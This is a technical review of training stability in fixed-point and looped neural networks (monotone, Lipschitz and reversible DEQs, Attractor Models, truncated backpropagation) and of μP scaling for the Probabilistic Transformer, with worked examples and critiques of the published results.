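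Winston and Kolter require that v·Wv ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖² for every vector v, where m is positive. This rules out a second fixed point. Suppose there were two, and let v be the difference between them. ReLU never reverses a change in its input or makes it larger, so ‖v‖² ≤ v·Wv. The condition then gives ‖v‖² ≤ (1 − m)‖v‖², which is possible only if v is zero. The proof that a fixed point exists comes from the theory of monotone operators, a branch of optimisation theory.

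Ordinary weights often satisfy the condition at the start but normally leave the permitted range during training. To prevent this, Winston and Kolter write

W = (1 − m)I − AᵀA + B − Bᵀ

and train A and B instead of W. The term AᵀA can only lower v·Wv, and B − Bᵀ contributes nothing to it, so every choice of A and B is safe. Conversely, every permitted W can take this form. The designer can therefore choose m in advance as a safety margin, a property that *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* (2026) also describes.

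The condition guarantees a single fixed point, but not that every solver will find it. In one dimension, it allows W = −5, where simply applying the layer repeatedly can still diverge. Winston and Kolter therefore use solvers proven to converge. The simpler one mixes the old state with the layer's output and converges if the steps are small enough. The faster one, Peaceman–Rachford splitting, converges for any positive step size but has to invert a matrix that contains W. For convolutions, they invert it using Fourier transforms, which makes each pass two to three times slower than an ordinary one.

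Stable training also depended on the solver in these experiments. Standard DEQs of the same structure, trained with Broyden's method, all diverged within a few epochs, even with 300 solver iterations allowed. This happened with both free weights and the restricted form of W, so restricting the weights was not enough to stabilize training. The monotone models with matching solvers trained successfully.

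Their largest model had about one million parameters and reached 89.0% on CIFAR-10 after 16 hours of training on one graphics processor. The DEQ that scored 93.6% in the 2021 paper had ten times as many parameters, so the gap does not show how much accuracy the restriction loses. The restriction more clearly reduces flexibility, because the guarantee applies to one linear map followed by a simple function, and attention, which multiplies tokens by one another, does not fit that form. Bai and colleagues called such structural solutions unscalable in 2021, and the million-parameter experiments neither confirm nor refute this.

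More recently, *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) limits the whole layer by controlling its Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two states. If L is below 1, applying the layer repeatedly converges to a single fixed point from any starting state. The Jacobian also cannot stretch any vector by more than L, so the backward solve converges too. This condition is stricter than monotonicity. For a linear layer with a one-number state, it requires the weight a to lie between −1 and 1, while the monotone condition only requires a to be below 1.

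Sato and Iiduka start from an image DEQ and modify several operations that could stretch the state. They normalise only by subtracting the mean, because also dividing by the spread of the numbers, as ordinary normalisation does, can greatly amplify small differences when that spread is close to zero. They cap the convolution weights and lower the slope of ReLU. They also replace the residual connection z + h(z) with a weighted average of z and h(z), because the plain sum can stretch distances even when h does not.

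The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for models with 10 million parameters. Speed is relative to the unmodified DEQ.

| Model | Bound on L | Accuracy | Average forward evaluations in training | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified DEQ | none | 93.2% | 17.9 | 1 |
| With Jacobian penalty | none | 91.9% | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Lipschitz DEQ | 14.43 | 93.7% | 16.0 | 1.3 |
| Lipschitz DEQ | 1.0 | 91.4% | 5.4 | 3.3 |
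| Lipschitz DEQ | 0.03 | 90.5% | 2.0 | 4.8 |

The most accurate version has no guarantee, and the one most clearly inside the guaranteed range scores 2.8 points below the unmodified model. This second version converges quickly because, as in the scalar example, a factor of 0.03 cuts the error more than a thousandfold in two steps. It therefore behaves almost like a two-layer network, and it is stable because it lacks nearly all the depth that a DEQ is supposed to provide.

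The bound is also a worst case that trained layers may never approach. When Sato and Iiduka removed the cap on the convolution weights from the L = 1.0 version, accuracy rose to 91.9% and the average number of forward evaluations fell to 3.8. Restoring ordinary normalisation raised accuracy to 92.8%, but the solver again reached its limit of 18 evaluations. They tested only CIFAR-10 and did not adapt the method to transformers.

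### Implicit depth or an energy?

DEQs are hard to train because of implicit depth, the requirement that the output be a fixed point of a repeated layer. Kuang and colleagues cite DEQs as evidence that mathematical transparency makes networks harder to train, but none of the repeated layers is derived from an energy. The language-model DEQ repeats an ordinary transformer block, with separate query, key and value matrices and a standard MLP, and the image DEQs repeat convolutional blocks. In the WikiText-103 comparison, an 18-layer stack of blocks similar to the language-model DEQ's trained normally.

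A model can be derived from an energy without this requirement. CRATE applies each layer once, and each layer has its own weights, so its gradient does not contain the factor (I − J)⁻¹. NRGPT repeats one layer, but only a fixed number of times. In the scalar example with a = 0.99, 12 repetitions multiply the gradient by about 11, compared with 100 at the fixed point.

However, deriving a DEQ's layer from an energy would not remove the problem. If the layer is a gradient step of size η, then I − J equals ηH, where H is the matrix of the energy's second derivatives. In a direction where the energy is almost flat, H is close to zero, so the solver moves slowly and the training gradient becomes very large. A steeply curved energy avoids this if the step is small enough.

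The monotone DEQ can be used to test whether an energy helps or hurts stability. If B is zero, W is symmetric, and with ReLU the fixed point is the state with no negative entries that minimises the energy ½z·(I − W)z − (Ux + b)·z. The condition on W makes this energy bowl-shaped, with a single minimum. Allowing B to vary adds rotations that no energy can produce, but the fixed point is still guaranteed to be unique. Training one model with B fixed at zero and another with B free to vary, using the same solver and the same number of weights, would show whether the energy itself affects stability. Winston and Kolter trained A and B together, so their results do not separate the effect of one from the other.

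## What has made larger fixed-point language models trainable?

A standard DEQ has to reach its fixed point, and its training uses a gradient formula that holds only there. Researchers who have trained fixed-point language models more successfully since 2025 have relaxed at least one of these requirements, and some have also abandoned the single-layer design.

### The gradient of an unfinished calculation

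When a DEQ's solver stops early, the model's gradient formula no longer matches the state it predicts from. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) removes this mismatch by differentiating the steps the solver took. Ordinary backpropagation can do that too, but it stores every intermediate state and so loses the DEQ's memory saving, whereas the paper's solver recomputes those states.

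It keeps two copies of the state, y and z, and updates them in turn:

y_new = (1 − β)y + βf(z, x)

z_new = (1 − β)z + βf(y_new, x)

Here f is the layer, x the input and β a step size. Because the second line uses the new y, the program can undo the whole step without inverting f:

z = (z_new − βf(y_new, x)) / (1 − β)

y = (y_new − βf(z, x)) / (1 − β)

For example, let f(z) = 0.5z + 1 and β = 0.5, with both copies starting at 0. One step gives y = 0.5 and z = 0.625. To go back, the program computes f(0.5) = 1.25, subtracts half of it from 0.625 and divides by 1 − β to recover z = 0. It then recovers y in the same way. Memory use stays constant however many steps the solver takes, but each step adds time. Because of the division, β cannot equal 1, and values close to 1 magnify rounding errors.

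If the layer shrinks distances by a factor k below 1, both copies converge to the fixed point for any positive β below 2/(1 + k). The gradient is correct whether or not this condition holds. McCallum and colleagues call it exact, meaning that it is the gradient of the finite calculation, up to rounding. They write that this "discrete, finite-precision graph is the model".

With 94 million parameters and 12 function evaluations, their model reached a perplexity of 23.2 on WikiText-103, compared with 24.0 for the original DEQ with 30 evaluations and 24.1 for Transformer-XL. Its perplexity was 23.4 with eight evaluations and 24.6 with four.

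McCallum and colleagues think the exact gradient explains most of the improvement. They tested this by varying the number of evaluations, and found that the model works well with few of them. But the solver and the layer size also changed between the two DEQs, so training the new layer with the old gradient would be a better test. The new model still uses a single layer, but it doesn't have to reach equilibrium. Its twelve evaluations amount to six paired steps, and the gradient doesn't require the state to have settled by then.

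### A transformer that proposes the answer

A DEQ normally starts its solver at zero, so the repeated layer has to build the whole representation. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, start it much closer to the end. In their Attractor Model, an ordinary transformer called the backbone first produces a proposal y₀, which is already a usable prediction of the next word. A smaller module A, one or two layers deep, then refines it by solving

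y* = A(y* + y₀).

The solver uses Anderson acceleration, which combines several recent states to guess the next one, and it stops when the state hardly changes.

They also simplified the backward pass by using a one-step gradient. When repeating the layer converges, the factor (I − J)⁻¹ in the exact gradient equals I + J + J² + ⋯, and the one-step gradient keeps only the first term. In the scalar layer with a slope of 0.9, that is a tenth of the full gradient. In a test with 60 million parameters, however, the one-step version reached a perplexity of 34.05, only slightly worse than the full gradient's 33.91. The full gradient took 4.8 times as much memory and 2.7 times as long per step.

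The solver's starting point mattered far more. Starting at zero raised perplexity from 34.05 to 43.87 and cut the share of tokens that converged from 99.7% to 71.3%. When the proposal was used only as the starting point and removed from the equation, just 12.4% of tokens converged. That version of the equation doesn't include the input, so its fixed points need not depend on the input.

The main experiments compared Attractor Models with ordinary transformers and with Parcae, a 2026 looped model by Prairie and colleagues. A looped model repeats a shared group of layers a limited number of times, without a solver. Parcae repeats its middle layers eight times on average. The table gives perplexity on held-out web text.

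| Parameters | Transformer | Parcae | Attractor Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 21.48 | 19.06 | 18.30 |
| 370 million | 15.79 | 14.49 | 14.03 |
| 770 million | 13.08 | 12.49 | 12.09 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.95 | | |

Attractor Models had the lowest perplexity at all three sizes and used 25% to 31% less training compute than Parcae. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad also state that their 770-million-parameter model outperforms the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, which trained on twice as much text, but this is true on only some measures. The smaller model did better on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (perplexity 15.2 against 17.3), and on the Core set of benchmark tasks (26.8 against 25.5). The transformer had lower perplexity on held-out text and scored slightly higher on the extended version of Core, though the difference in score is within the reported margins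 of error.

A more serious problem with the comparison at equal size is that the two models may differ in depth. The published settings list 37 layers for the 770-million-parameter Attractor Model and 18 layers of the same width for the matching transformer. A standard layer of that width has about 20 million weights, so the transformer would have only about 400 million parameters, including word embeddings. The other 370 million or so may be outside the standard layers, or the published settings may contain a mistake. If the settings are correct, the Attractor Model has about twice as many layers even before its solver runs, which could account for much of its lead.

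Their most surprising finding, which also relates to the backbone's depth, is that training made the solver nearly unnecessary. Models of every size performed best after one iteration, and decoding the backbone's proposal with no iterations gave almost the same quality. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalization. The proposal and the fixed point are vectors of the same kind, so a gradient that improves the fixed point also trains the backbone to start near it. In the DEQ they trained for comparison, the solver needed more and more iterations as training went on, whereas in the Attractor Model the number quickly fell to the minimum allowed and stayed there.

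This removes the drift towards slow convergence, probably because the model no longer needs the repeated layer for depth. But 35 of the 37 layers in the largest model form an ordinary transformer. Kuang and colleagues complain that remedies tend to weaken a model's white-box character, and that complaint applies more strongly here than to Jacobian regularisation. It is also unclear how much the attractor module contributes, because Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad do not report training the 35-layer backbone alone on the same text.

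They also offer a theoretical reason for the stability, arguing that the huge gradients near an eigenvalue of 1 keep training from becoming unstable. The one-step gradient omits the factor that makes those gradients huge, so the argument cannot explain why models trained with the one-step gradient were stable. An eigenvalue can also leave the stable range through −1, where that factor stays small.

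It is unclear whether the largest model used the one-step gradient. The text describes it as the method for all the language models, but the settings for the 770-million-parameter model list a full backward solve with a cap on gradient size. For small models that solve Sudoku puzzles, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad used a more accurate approximation because they expected a single term to be too crude with only about 1,000 training examples.

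### Gradients through the last few loops

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, trained looped models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, not counting word embeddings. Each has one ordinary layer at the start, two layers that repeat, and one ordinary layer at the end. The model runs a chosen number of loops, usually about five, without a solver, and predicts from the resulting state.

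Near a fixed point, a change in the weights alters the final state by some amount B through the last loop, by JB through the loop before it, by J²B through the one before that, and so on. Keeping only the last b loops gives

B + JB + J²B + … + Jᵇ⁻¹B.

In the scalar layer with a slope of 0.9, four terms add up to 3.44 when B is 1, which is about 34% of the full gradient.

There are two ways to calculate these terms. An endpoint gradient evaluates J and B at the final state and reuses them for every term. This works once the state has settled, because J and B are then nearly the same in all the late loops. At the start of training the state has not settled, and the gradient can point in the wrong direction. Suppose the layer is f(z) = az + 1 with a = −0.75. Starting from zero, three loops produce the states 1, 0.25 and 0.81, while the fixed point is 0.57. The true gradient of the third state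 with respect to a is −0.5, so raising a slightly would lower the output. The two-term endpoint gradient is (1 + a) × 0.81, or about +0.2, which has the wrong sign for this output but the right sign for the fixed point, which rises with a.

Truncated backpropagation uses the values of J and B from the states the model visited. In this example, going back through two loops gives −0.5. The result is the exact gradient for those loops with the earlier state held fixed, whether or not a fixed point exists. As the states converge, this gradient becomes the series above.

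Huang and colleagues compared the methods at 100 million parameters, using five loops in every run. With the two-term endpoint gradient, training collapsed within 1,024 steps at all five learning rates they tried. With truncated backpropagation through two loops, the model trained from the start. With only one term, the methods are nearly the same because there is no J to evaluate at the wrong point. This may be why Attractor Models could use a one-step gradient without a similar collapse.

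Truncation also changed what the loop learned. Huang and colleagues tested this using the transformer's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens during text generation so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. A looped model normally keeps a separate set of keys and values for every loop. If its states settle, the sets from the later loops are nearly the same, and keeping only the final one should do little harm. The table shows this test and another, in which the model runs for far more loops than in training.

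| Backward pass | Perplexity at 5 loops | Perplexity at 64 loops | Rise in perplexity with final cache only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through all 5 loops | 20.6 | 26.1 | 21.9% |
| Through the last 2 loops | 22.3 | 22.7 | 2.9% |

Full backpropagation predicted better than truncated backpropagation at five loops, but the model had learned a procedure with exactly five steps. Huang and colleagues explain that truncation does not reward computation specific to the early loops. It trains the last loops to make a good prediction from whatever state they receive, which favours states that further loops do not change. The model also has to receive the input again at every loop. Without this, the truncated version failed, with a perplexity above 1,000.

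The researchers compared fixed and random numbers of loops in models with 1.6 billion parameters. One model drew the number from a fixed distribution with a mean of five, taken from Huginn, an earlier looped model. Another learned its distribution during training, favouring numbers of loops that gave good predictions while keeping the choice varied. The scores are percentages on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

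| Loops during training | Complete cache | Final cache only |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 50.6 | 21.2 |
| Random, fixed distribution | 44.1 | 47.6 |
| Random, learned distribution | 50.3 | 47.9 |

The model that always ran five loops had the highest score of the three with its complete cache, so its training had not failed. It lost more than half its score when it kept only the final cache, because its states were not settled enough for one set to replace the others.

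The difference between the three runs comes from whether the depth varied, not from truncation. In the models with random depth, the backward pass covered up to ten loops and the average depth was five, so most training steps backpropagated through every loop. A test at 400 million parameters supports this. With random depths, even a model trained with full backpropagation improved slightly between 5 and 64 loops and lost nothing with the smaller cache. Backpropagating through four or more loops came within 1% of that model's perplexity, while backpropagating through only one made perplexity 15% worse. In these models truncation mainly saves memory; memory use rose from 48 to 124 gigabytes as the backward pass lengthened from 5 to 15 loops.

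Huang and colleagues found one clear case of training instability. A 100-million-parameter model that averaged 25 loops and combined its state with the input through a learned matrix reached an infinite or undefined loss at all five learning rates they tried. They traced the state's growth to that matrix, and normalising the state at the end of each loop kept the values finite. Parcae addresses the same weakness by multiplying each entry of the old state by a learned factor between 0 and 1 before adding the input. This step can't enlarge the old state, but the transformer layers that follow still can, so the factor alone does not guarantee convergence.

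The looped models showed no sign of a capacity ceiling. The learned-distribution model's perplexity was 13.6% higher than that of an ordinary transformer with twelve separate layers at the smallest size, 8.9% higher at the middle size and 6.3% higher at the largest. The twelve-layer transformer needed about the same training compute but had three times as many weights. The learned-distribution model did far better than a transformer with four separate layers and the same number of weights. Huang and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so small differences between the looped models mean little.

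### Does a fixed point help anyone understand the model?

The case for studying fixed points rests partly on a 2026 mechanistic analysis of looped language models by Blayney and colleagues. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that, in this analysis, the states of the vast majority of tokens converged to a fixed point, although in standard looped training this behaviour appeared only late. These fixed points were found in trained networks that nobody had built around an equilibrium equation, whereas a DEQ is defined by its fixed point.

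A settled state is convenient to study because an analyst can look at one vector per token instead of a long series. The number of loops before a token settles also indicates where the model needed more computation. In one of Huang and colleagues' small models, all but two of about 13,700 tokens settled within 32 loops, meaning that each further loop changed their state by less than 2%. Later words sometimes settled before earlier ones, and a token's position was only weakly correlated with how long it took to settle (a rank correlation of 0.14). According to Huang and colleagues, another 2026 design, Fixed-Point Reasoners, stops looping when its state converges.

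The number of states that count as settled depends heavily on the tolerance. With a much stricter tolerance, about a third of 304 test passages failed to settle within 1,024 loops, and those that did settle typically needed more than a hundred. The models normally run five loops, so an analyst who computed the exact fixed point would often be studying a state that the model never reaches in use.

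A model can make good predictions even when its state has not settled. Huang and colleagues give the example of a state with one part that stays constant and another that changes sign on every loop. If the output layer reads only the constant part, the loss looks steady while the state keeps changing. Researchers therefore have to measure the internal states to check whether they have settled.

To find out why a fixed-point model predicted one word rather than another, researchers need the same tools as for an ordinary transformer, because even an exact fixed point doesn't reveal what its numbers represent. With Attractor Models, researchers can also decode every intermediate state into word probabilities. In the trained models, though, those probabilities hardly change between iterations, and most of the explanation lies in the ordinary layers of the backbone.

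## Why do a probabilistic transformer's settings fail to carry over to larger models?

Like the looped models, the Probabilistic Transformer repeats one layer with the same weights, but each repetition is meant to improve an estimate of probabilities. Kuang and colleagues report that its best settings change with size, but not that it diverges as it grows. Much of the difficulty arises because the probabilities get smaller as the model gets wider.

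### Hidden labels and dependency heads

*Probabilistic Transformer* (Wu and Tu, 2023) starts from dependency grammar, which links each word in a sentence to another word, called its head. In "dogs bark", the head of "dogs" is "bark". The model gives each word a hidden label, which is one of N possibilities and might act like a part of speech, and a hidden link to its head. It has several parallel sets of these links, called channels, which are much like the attention heads of an ordinary transformer.

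Tu explains in the slides *Probabilistic Transformer* that backpropagation adjusts the model's scores to improve its predictions of masked words or its performance on some other task. The model is not given the correct labels or heads.

The model uses two kinds of score. S(w, a) measures how well label a suits word w, and T(a, b) measures how well a word with label a goes with a head that has label b. Each channel has its own T. The model scores a complete choice of labels and heads by adding up all the scores involved. The probability of that choice is proportional to the exponential of the total. The exponentials of the individual scores are called potentials, and a model of this kind is a conditional random field (CRF).

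Exact probabilities require dividing by 𝒵, the sum of these exponentials over all possible choices. With 384 labels, a 20-word sentence can be labelled in more than 10⁵¹ ways, so Wu and Tu use an approximation.

### Mean-field inference

Mean-field inference replaces the joint distribution with independent ones. Let Qᵢ(a) be the estimated probability that word i has label a, and let Aᵢ(j) be the estimated probability that word j is its head. The method looks for distributions that lower the variational free energy

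F = E − H.

Here E is minus the average total score, and H is the entropy, which measures how spread out the distributions are. Lowering E shifts probability towards choices with high scores, while raising H spreads it more evenly. F is never less than −log 𝒵 and equals it only when the estimate matches the true joint distribution, so lowering F improves the approximation.

If every other distribution stays fixed, the best Aᵢ or Qᵢ is a softmax of the average score that each option would receive. With one channel, the updates are

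Aᵢ(j) ∝ exp(Σₐ Σ_b Qᵢ(a) Qⱼ(b) T(a, b))

Qᵢ(a) ∝ exp(S(wᵢ, a) + Σⱼ Aᵢ(j) Σ_b Qⱼ(b) T(a, b) + Σⱼ Aⱼ(i) Σ_b Qⱼ(b) T(b, a)),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The sums inside the exponentials are called messages. The label of word i receives one message from its possible heads and another from its possible dependents, the words that may have it as their head.

In "dogs bark", each word has only one possible head, so only the labels, noun or verb, are uncertain. Suppose the word scores make "dogs" a noun with probability 0.88 and "bark" a noun or a verb with probability 0.5 each. Let T be 2 for a noun whose head is a verb and 0 for every other pair. The message from "dogs" as a dependent then adds 1.76 to the verb score of "bark", and the message from "dogs" as a possible head adds 0.24 to the noun score. After one update, "bark" is a verb with probability 0.82.

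### The match with attention

A full table T has N² entries per channel, so Wu and Tu usually write it as UVᵀ, where U and V have N rows and r columns, and r is called the rank. The score for choosing word j as the head of word i is then the inner product of a query, QᵢU, and a key, QⱼV. Softmax turns these scores into attention weights. The label update uses them to take a weighted average of the vectors QⱼV, then multiplies the result by Uᵀ. V therefore supplies both the keys and the values, and U supplies both the queries and the output matrix. Attention derived from an energy has the same kind of weight tying.

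Ordinary attention has no counterpart to the message from dependents. Wu and Tu remove this message by assuming that T is symmetric, which they conclude makes the head probabilities symmetric and the two messages equal. But softmax normalises each word's scores separately, so symmetric scores do not guarantee symmetric probabilities. For example, suppose a sentence has three words, the score between words 1 and 2 is 1, and both of their scores with word 3 are 0. The probability that word 3 is the head of word 1 is then 0.27, but the probability that word 1 is the head of word 3 is 0.5.

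Kuang and colleagues leave the message from dependents out of the label update, and so do Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Potential of Probabilistic Transformer for Time Series Modeling*. In the example above, omitting that message would lower the probability that "bark" is a verb from 0.82 to 0.44. Xiong and colleagues also call a transformer's attention and feed-forward layers mathematically equivalent to mean-field inference. Wu and Tu more cautiously describe a resemblance, and warn that tying the key and value matrices of an ordinary transformer may make it perform worse.

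The model adds the original word scores S at every iteration, which acts partly like a residual connection. It also normally applies softmax to the labels at each iteration. Wu and Tu skip the softmax in the last iteration because the raw scores produce better results, so the network's output vectors are not probabilities.

In 2023, the probabilistic transformer did well on small datasets. It beat an ordinary transformer at recognising names in text (an F1 score of 75.5 against 74.0), but was worse at predicting masked words in the Penn Treebank (perplexity 62.9 against 58.4). For most tasks it had between a fifth and a half as many parameters as the ordinary transformer. In preliminary tests on larger datasets it fell well behind, which was the first report of its poor scaling. Wu and Tu suggested that the lack of a feed-forward layer might be the cause, so limited capacity may have contributed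 as well as tuning.

An appendix to their paper describes a possible replacement for that layer. Each word also receives a hidden topic, one of M, and B(g, a) is the score for pairing topic g with label a. The topic update multiplies the label probabilities by B, applies softmax and multiplies by B again, much like an MLP with tied weights. This replacement brought no significant improvement in 2023, but the 2026 model includes it, so that model's results at larger sizes reflect both this component and the new scaling rules.

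### Six message weights

A mean-field update can go wrong numerically if one message is much weaker than another. With N equally likely labels, the score for choosing a head is the average of N² entries of T. If those entries are independent and random with a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1/N. With several hundred labels, every possible head receives almost the same score, and attention is nearly uniform.

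Wu and Tu correct this by multiplying the message to the heads by N before applying softmax. The current model's six extra hyperparameters are factors of this kind, called message weights, though Kuang and colleagues do not list them.

The message weights interact with the learning rate because both affect how quickly a score changes. Suppose a score is mθ, where m is a message weight and θ is a learned number. Adam, a widely used optimiser, moves θ by roughly the learning rate η at each step, so the score moves by about mη. With m = 10 and η = 0.001, the score changes as fast as with m = 1 and η = 0.01, although the initial scores differ. Raising one setting therefore changes the best value of the other, which makes it hard to tune six weights one at a time when they share a learning rate.

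The best weights also depend on width. By the averaging argument, a head message must be multiplied by about 256 in a model with 256 labels and by about 1,536 in a model with 1,536. If the tuned factor stays at 256, the message in the larger model is six times too weak at the start of training. Wu and Tu's default factor of N avoids this error, but their calculation covers only random scores. Training makes the scores line up with the label distributions, so their average no longer shrinks at the same rate as width grows.

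Kuang and colleagues describe the shifts in the best settings as drastic, but they publish no search over the original model's settings at several sizes. The averaging argument explains why shifts should occur, but not how large they are in practice.

### How μP keeps typical sizes constant

The scaling rules of Maximal Update Parametrization (μP) keep the numbers inside a network at a similar size as its width N grows. They rely on the difference between random sums and aligned ones. If N terms are each +1 or −1 at random, most of them cancel and their sum is typically about √N in size, whereas terms that all have the same sign add up to N in size.

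| Width N | Typical random sum | Aligned sum |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 256 |
| 1,536 | 39 | 1,536 |

A layer's initial weights are random, so a weighted sum of N inputs stays near 1 at any width if each weight has a typical size of 1/√N. Training changes the weights in directions related to the inputs, so the effects of these changes add up rather than mostly cancelling. With Adam, a step at learning rate η can move the layer's output by about ηN. The learning rate for hidden weights therefore has to shrink in proportion to 1/N to keep that movement constant as width grows.

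The standard parametrisation scales the initial weights this way but leaves the learning rate unchanged. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced tuning by μP, reports that the best learning rate for an ordinary MLP changed about tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. Using the small network's best rate in the largest network gave very poor results or made training diverge. *u-μP* (2024) describes the same imbalance, in which parts of the network blow up or stop learning.

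μP also changes attention. An inner product of random queries and keys of length r has a typical size of √r, but training can align the vectors and raise it to about r. Dividing by √r makes random scores independent of length, but aligned scores still grow. With r = 64 the aligned score is 8, and with r = 256 it is 16. Dividing by r keeps it at 1.

*Tensor Programs V* tuned settings on a 40-million-parameter transformer, copied them to a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, and improved on that model's published results. The tuning took 7% as much computation as pretraining the large model.

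Kuang and colleagues assign the Probabilistic Transformer's weights to the three groups that μP uses.

| Group | Main weights | Initial variance | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Word scores S | 1 | η |
| Hidden | U, V and topic scores B | 1/N | η/N |
| Output | Matrix that predicts words from the final state | 1/N² | η/N in the main text, η in the appendix |

The two learning rates for the output matrix cannot both be right. *Tensor Programs V* gives η/N for Adam. With a constant rate of η, each step could change the predicted scores in proportion to N, so six times as much at width 1,536 as at width 256. The constant rate would be correct if the model also divided its output by N, but the appendix includes no such division. It is unclear from the published text which rate the experiments used.

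### Moving the multipliers into the probability model

The usual μP rules assume that a typical activation is about 1. Label probabilities must add up to 1, so with N labels a typical entry is about 1/N. Multiplying the entries by N brings them to the right size, but they are then no longer probabilities. For example, four equally likely labels have probabilities of 0.25 each, and multiplying by 4 makes each entry 1 and their sum 4.

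Kuang and colleagues instead change the CRF and its free energy so that the required factors appear in the updates. They define a temperature τ = N/r and use the potentials

exp(τS), exp(τNT) and exp(τMB).

They also multiply the entropy of each label distribution by τ, while leaving the entropy of each head distribution with a weight of 1. The average score for choosing word j as the head of word i is now

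τN Σₐ Σ_b Qᵢ(a) Qⱼ(b) T(a, b) = (N²/r)(QᵢU)·(QⱼV) = (1/r)(NQᵢU)·(NQⱼV).

The vectors NQᵢU and NQⱼV are the query and key that μP requires, and the score is their inner product divided by r. Because the head entropy has a weight of 1, applying softmax to this score gives the new attention weights.

For the labels, minimising E − τH means dividing the average scores by τ before softmax. This cancels the τ in the potentials. In the form that Kuang and colleagues publish, the score for label a is

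S(wᵢ, a) + Σⱼ Aᵢ(j) Σ_b NQⱼ(b) T(a, b) + Σ_g MGᵢ(g) B(g, a),

where Gᵢ(g) is the estimated probability of topic g. Label and topic probabilities enter with factors of N and M, which bring their typical entries back to about 1. The stored distributions Qᵢ still add up to 1.

A programmer could get the same numbers by inserting the factors N, M and 1/r by hand, since Kuang and colleagues prove that their changes are equivalent to rescaling activations. The advantage of their repair is that it preserves a probabilistic explanation for the calculation, so its value depends on whether that explanation is sound.

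The derivation does not specify an entropy weight for the topics. With a weight of 1, the topic scores would contain an uncancelled τ and grow with width whenever the rank stays fixed. A weight of M/r would remove this growth.

With the repair, designers can widen the model in two ways. They can add channels at a fixed rank, in which case τ grows with N, or raise the rank with a fixed number of channels, in which case τ stays constant. Kuang and colleagues do not report results comparing the two.

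### Does the new free energy still bound anything?

With unequal entropy weights, the new objective can fall below −log 𝒵 for the CRF that Kuang and colleagues define. Take one word with two labels, give both a score of 0, and set τ = 4. Then 𝒵 = 2, and −log 𝒵 is about −0.69. Ordinary free energy reaches this value when both labels have probability ½. At the same probabilities, the new objective is −4 log 2, or about −2.77. The new objective is therefore not an upper bound on −log 𝒵, so lowering it need not bring the estimate closer to the true distribution.

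The label probabilities also become flatter than the model's CRF implies, though the activations are still probabilities. If the scores of the two labels differ by 0.69, the potentials exp(τS) make one label 16 times as probable as the other, but the update makes it only twice as probable.

A different CRF restores the bound when τ is a whole number. It gives each word τ labels instead of one, and all τ labellings of the sentence share the same heads and topics. It has no τ in its potentials, and every entropy has a weight of 1. Each head receives the same message τ times, once from each labelling, while each label receives its own messages once. If the labellings start identical, mean-field updates keep them identical, and their ordinary free energy equals Kuang and colleagues' objective with a topic weight of 1. In the example, four labels with two options each have 16 joint choices, and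 −log 16 is −2.77.

Unequal weights therefore do not rule out a proper probabilistic model, but the resulting model differs from the one Kuang and colleagues describe. With a rank of 64, which Wu and Tu used for masked-word prediction, each word would have 4 labels at width 256 and 24 at width 1,536. Widening the model would then change its assumptions about a word. The number of labels stays constant if the rank grows in proportion to the width.

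The bound also matters less here than in many probabilistic models, where 𝒵 is the likelihood of the observed data and lowering the free energy helps train the model. In the Probabilistic Transformer, 𝒵 only normalises the probabilities of labels, heads and topics for a given sentence. Training lowers the error in predicting masked words from an output layer outside the CRF, and the loss has no free-energy term.

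Missing messages are a more direct problem for the white-box claim. The messages from heads and dependents both come from the same term in E, so minimising the free energy requires both, with equal weight. The published label update contains only one, so in general it does not minimise the stated objective. Even with both messages, the free energy could rise, because the model updates all labels at once, and updates that would each lower it alone can raise it when made together. Wu and Tu cite a convergence result for a related algorithm, but it requires suitable step sizes, and by default their model always takes the full step.

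Kuang and colleagues leave the six tunable weights out of their free energy. Rescaling the potentials and entropies can absorb most weights on individual messages, but it cannot absorb different weights on the messages from heads and dependents. Without a list of the six weights, readers cannot check whether the tuned model still has a free energy.

In an appendix, Kuang and colleagues give a further reason for the temperature. They estimate that the entropy term is much larger than E early in training, and conclude that it drives the label distribution away from uniform. The term instead drives the distribution towards uniform, because minimising E − τH favours high entropy and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy possible. Labels become more certain only as training changes the scores.

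The same appendix assumes that trained distributions concentrate on a few labels, but the scaling argument needs them to stay spread out. If the scores of 1,536 labels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the distribution has the same entropy as an even spread over about 930 labels, and typical entries of NQᵢ are near 1, as required. If one label has all the probability, its entry is 1,536 and the rest are zero. With randomly initialised U and V and a rank of 64, attention scores between two such words would typically be around 190, so softmax would put nearly all its weight on a single word, almost regardless of small differences. Measuring the entropy of trained models at several widths would show which assumption holds.

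### Did the settings transfer?

The scaling rules work despite these gaps in the theory, because they depend on the sizes of numbers in the final calculation. Kuang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the six message weights on a model with 256 labels and about 17 million parameters. They then used the same base settings at every larger size, up to 0.4 billion parameters.

To check the result at width 1,536, they trained 62 more models, randomly varying all seven settings for each one by up to 20% in either direction. Most had a higher loss than the model with the transferred settings. A few had a lower loss, by at most 0.4%.

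Kuang and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that the transferred settings are among the best 5% in this neighbourhood. If the settings were not, each random sample would have at least a 5% chance of beating them, and the chance that all 62 would fail is at most 0.95⁶², or about 4%. This argument requires that no sample does better. Some samples did score better, but Kuang and colleagues treat them as ties because the differences are small enough to be training noise. They report no repeated runs that would show how large the noise is. If one sample was truly better, the same reasoning supports only the best 7.4%, and if three were, only the best 12%.

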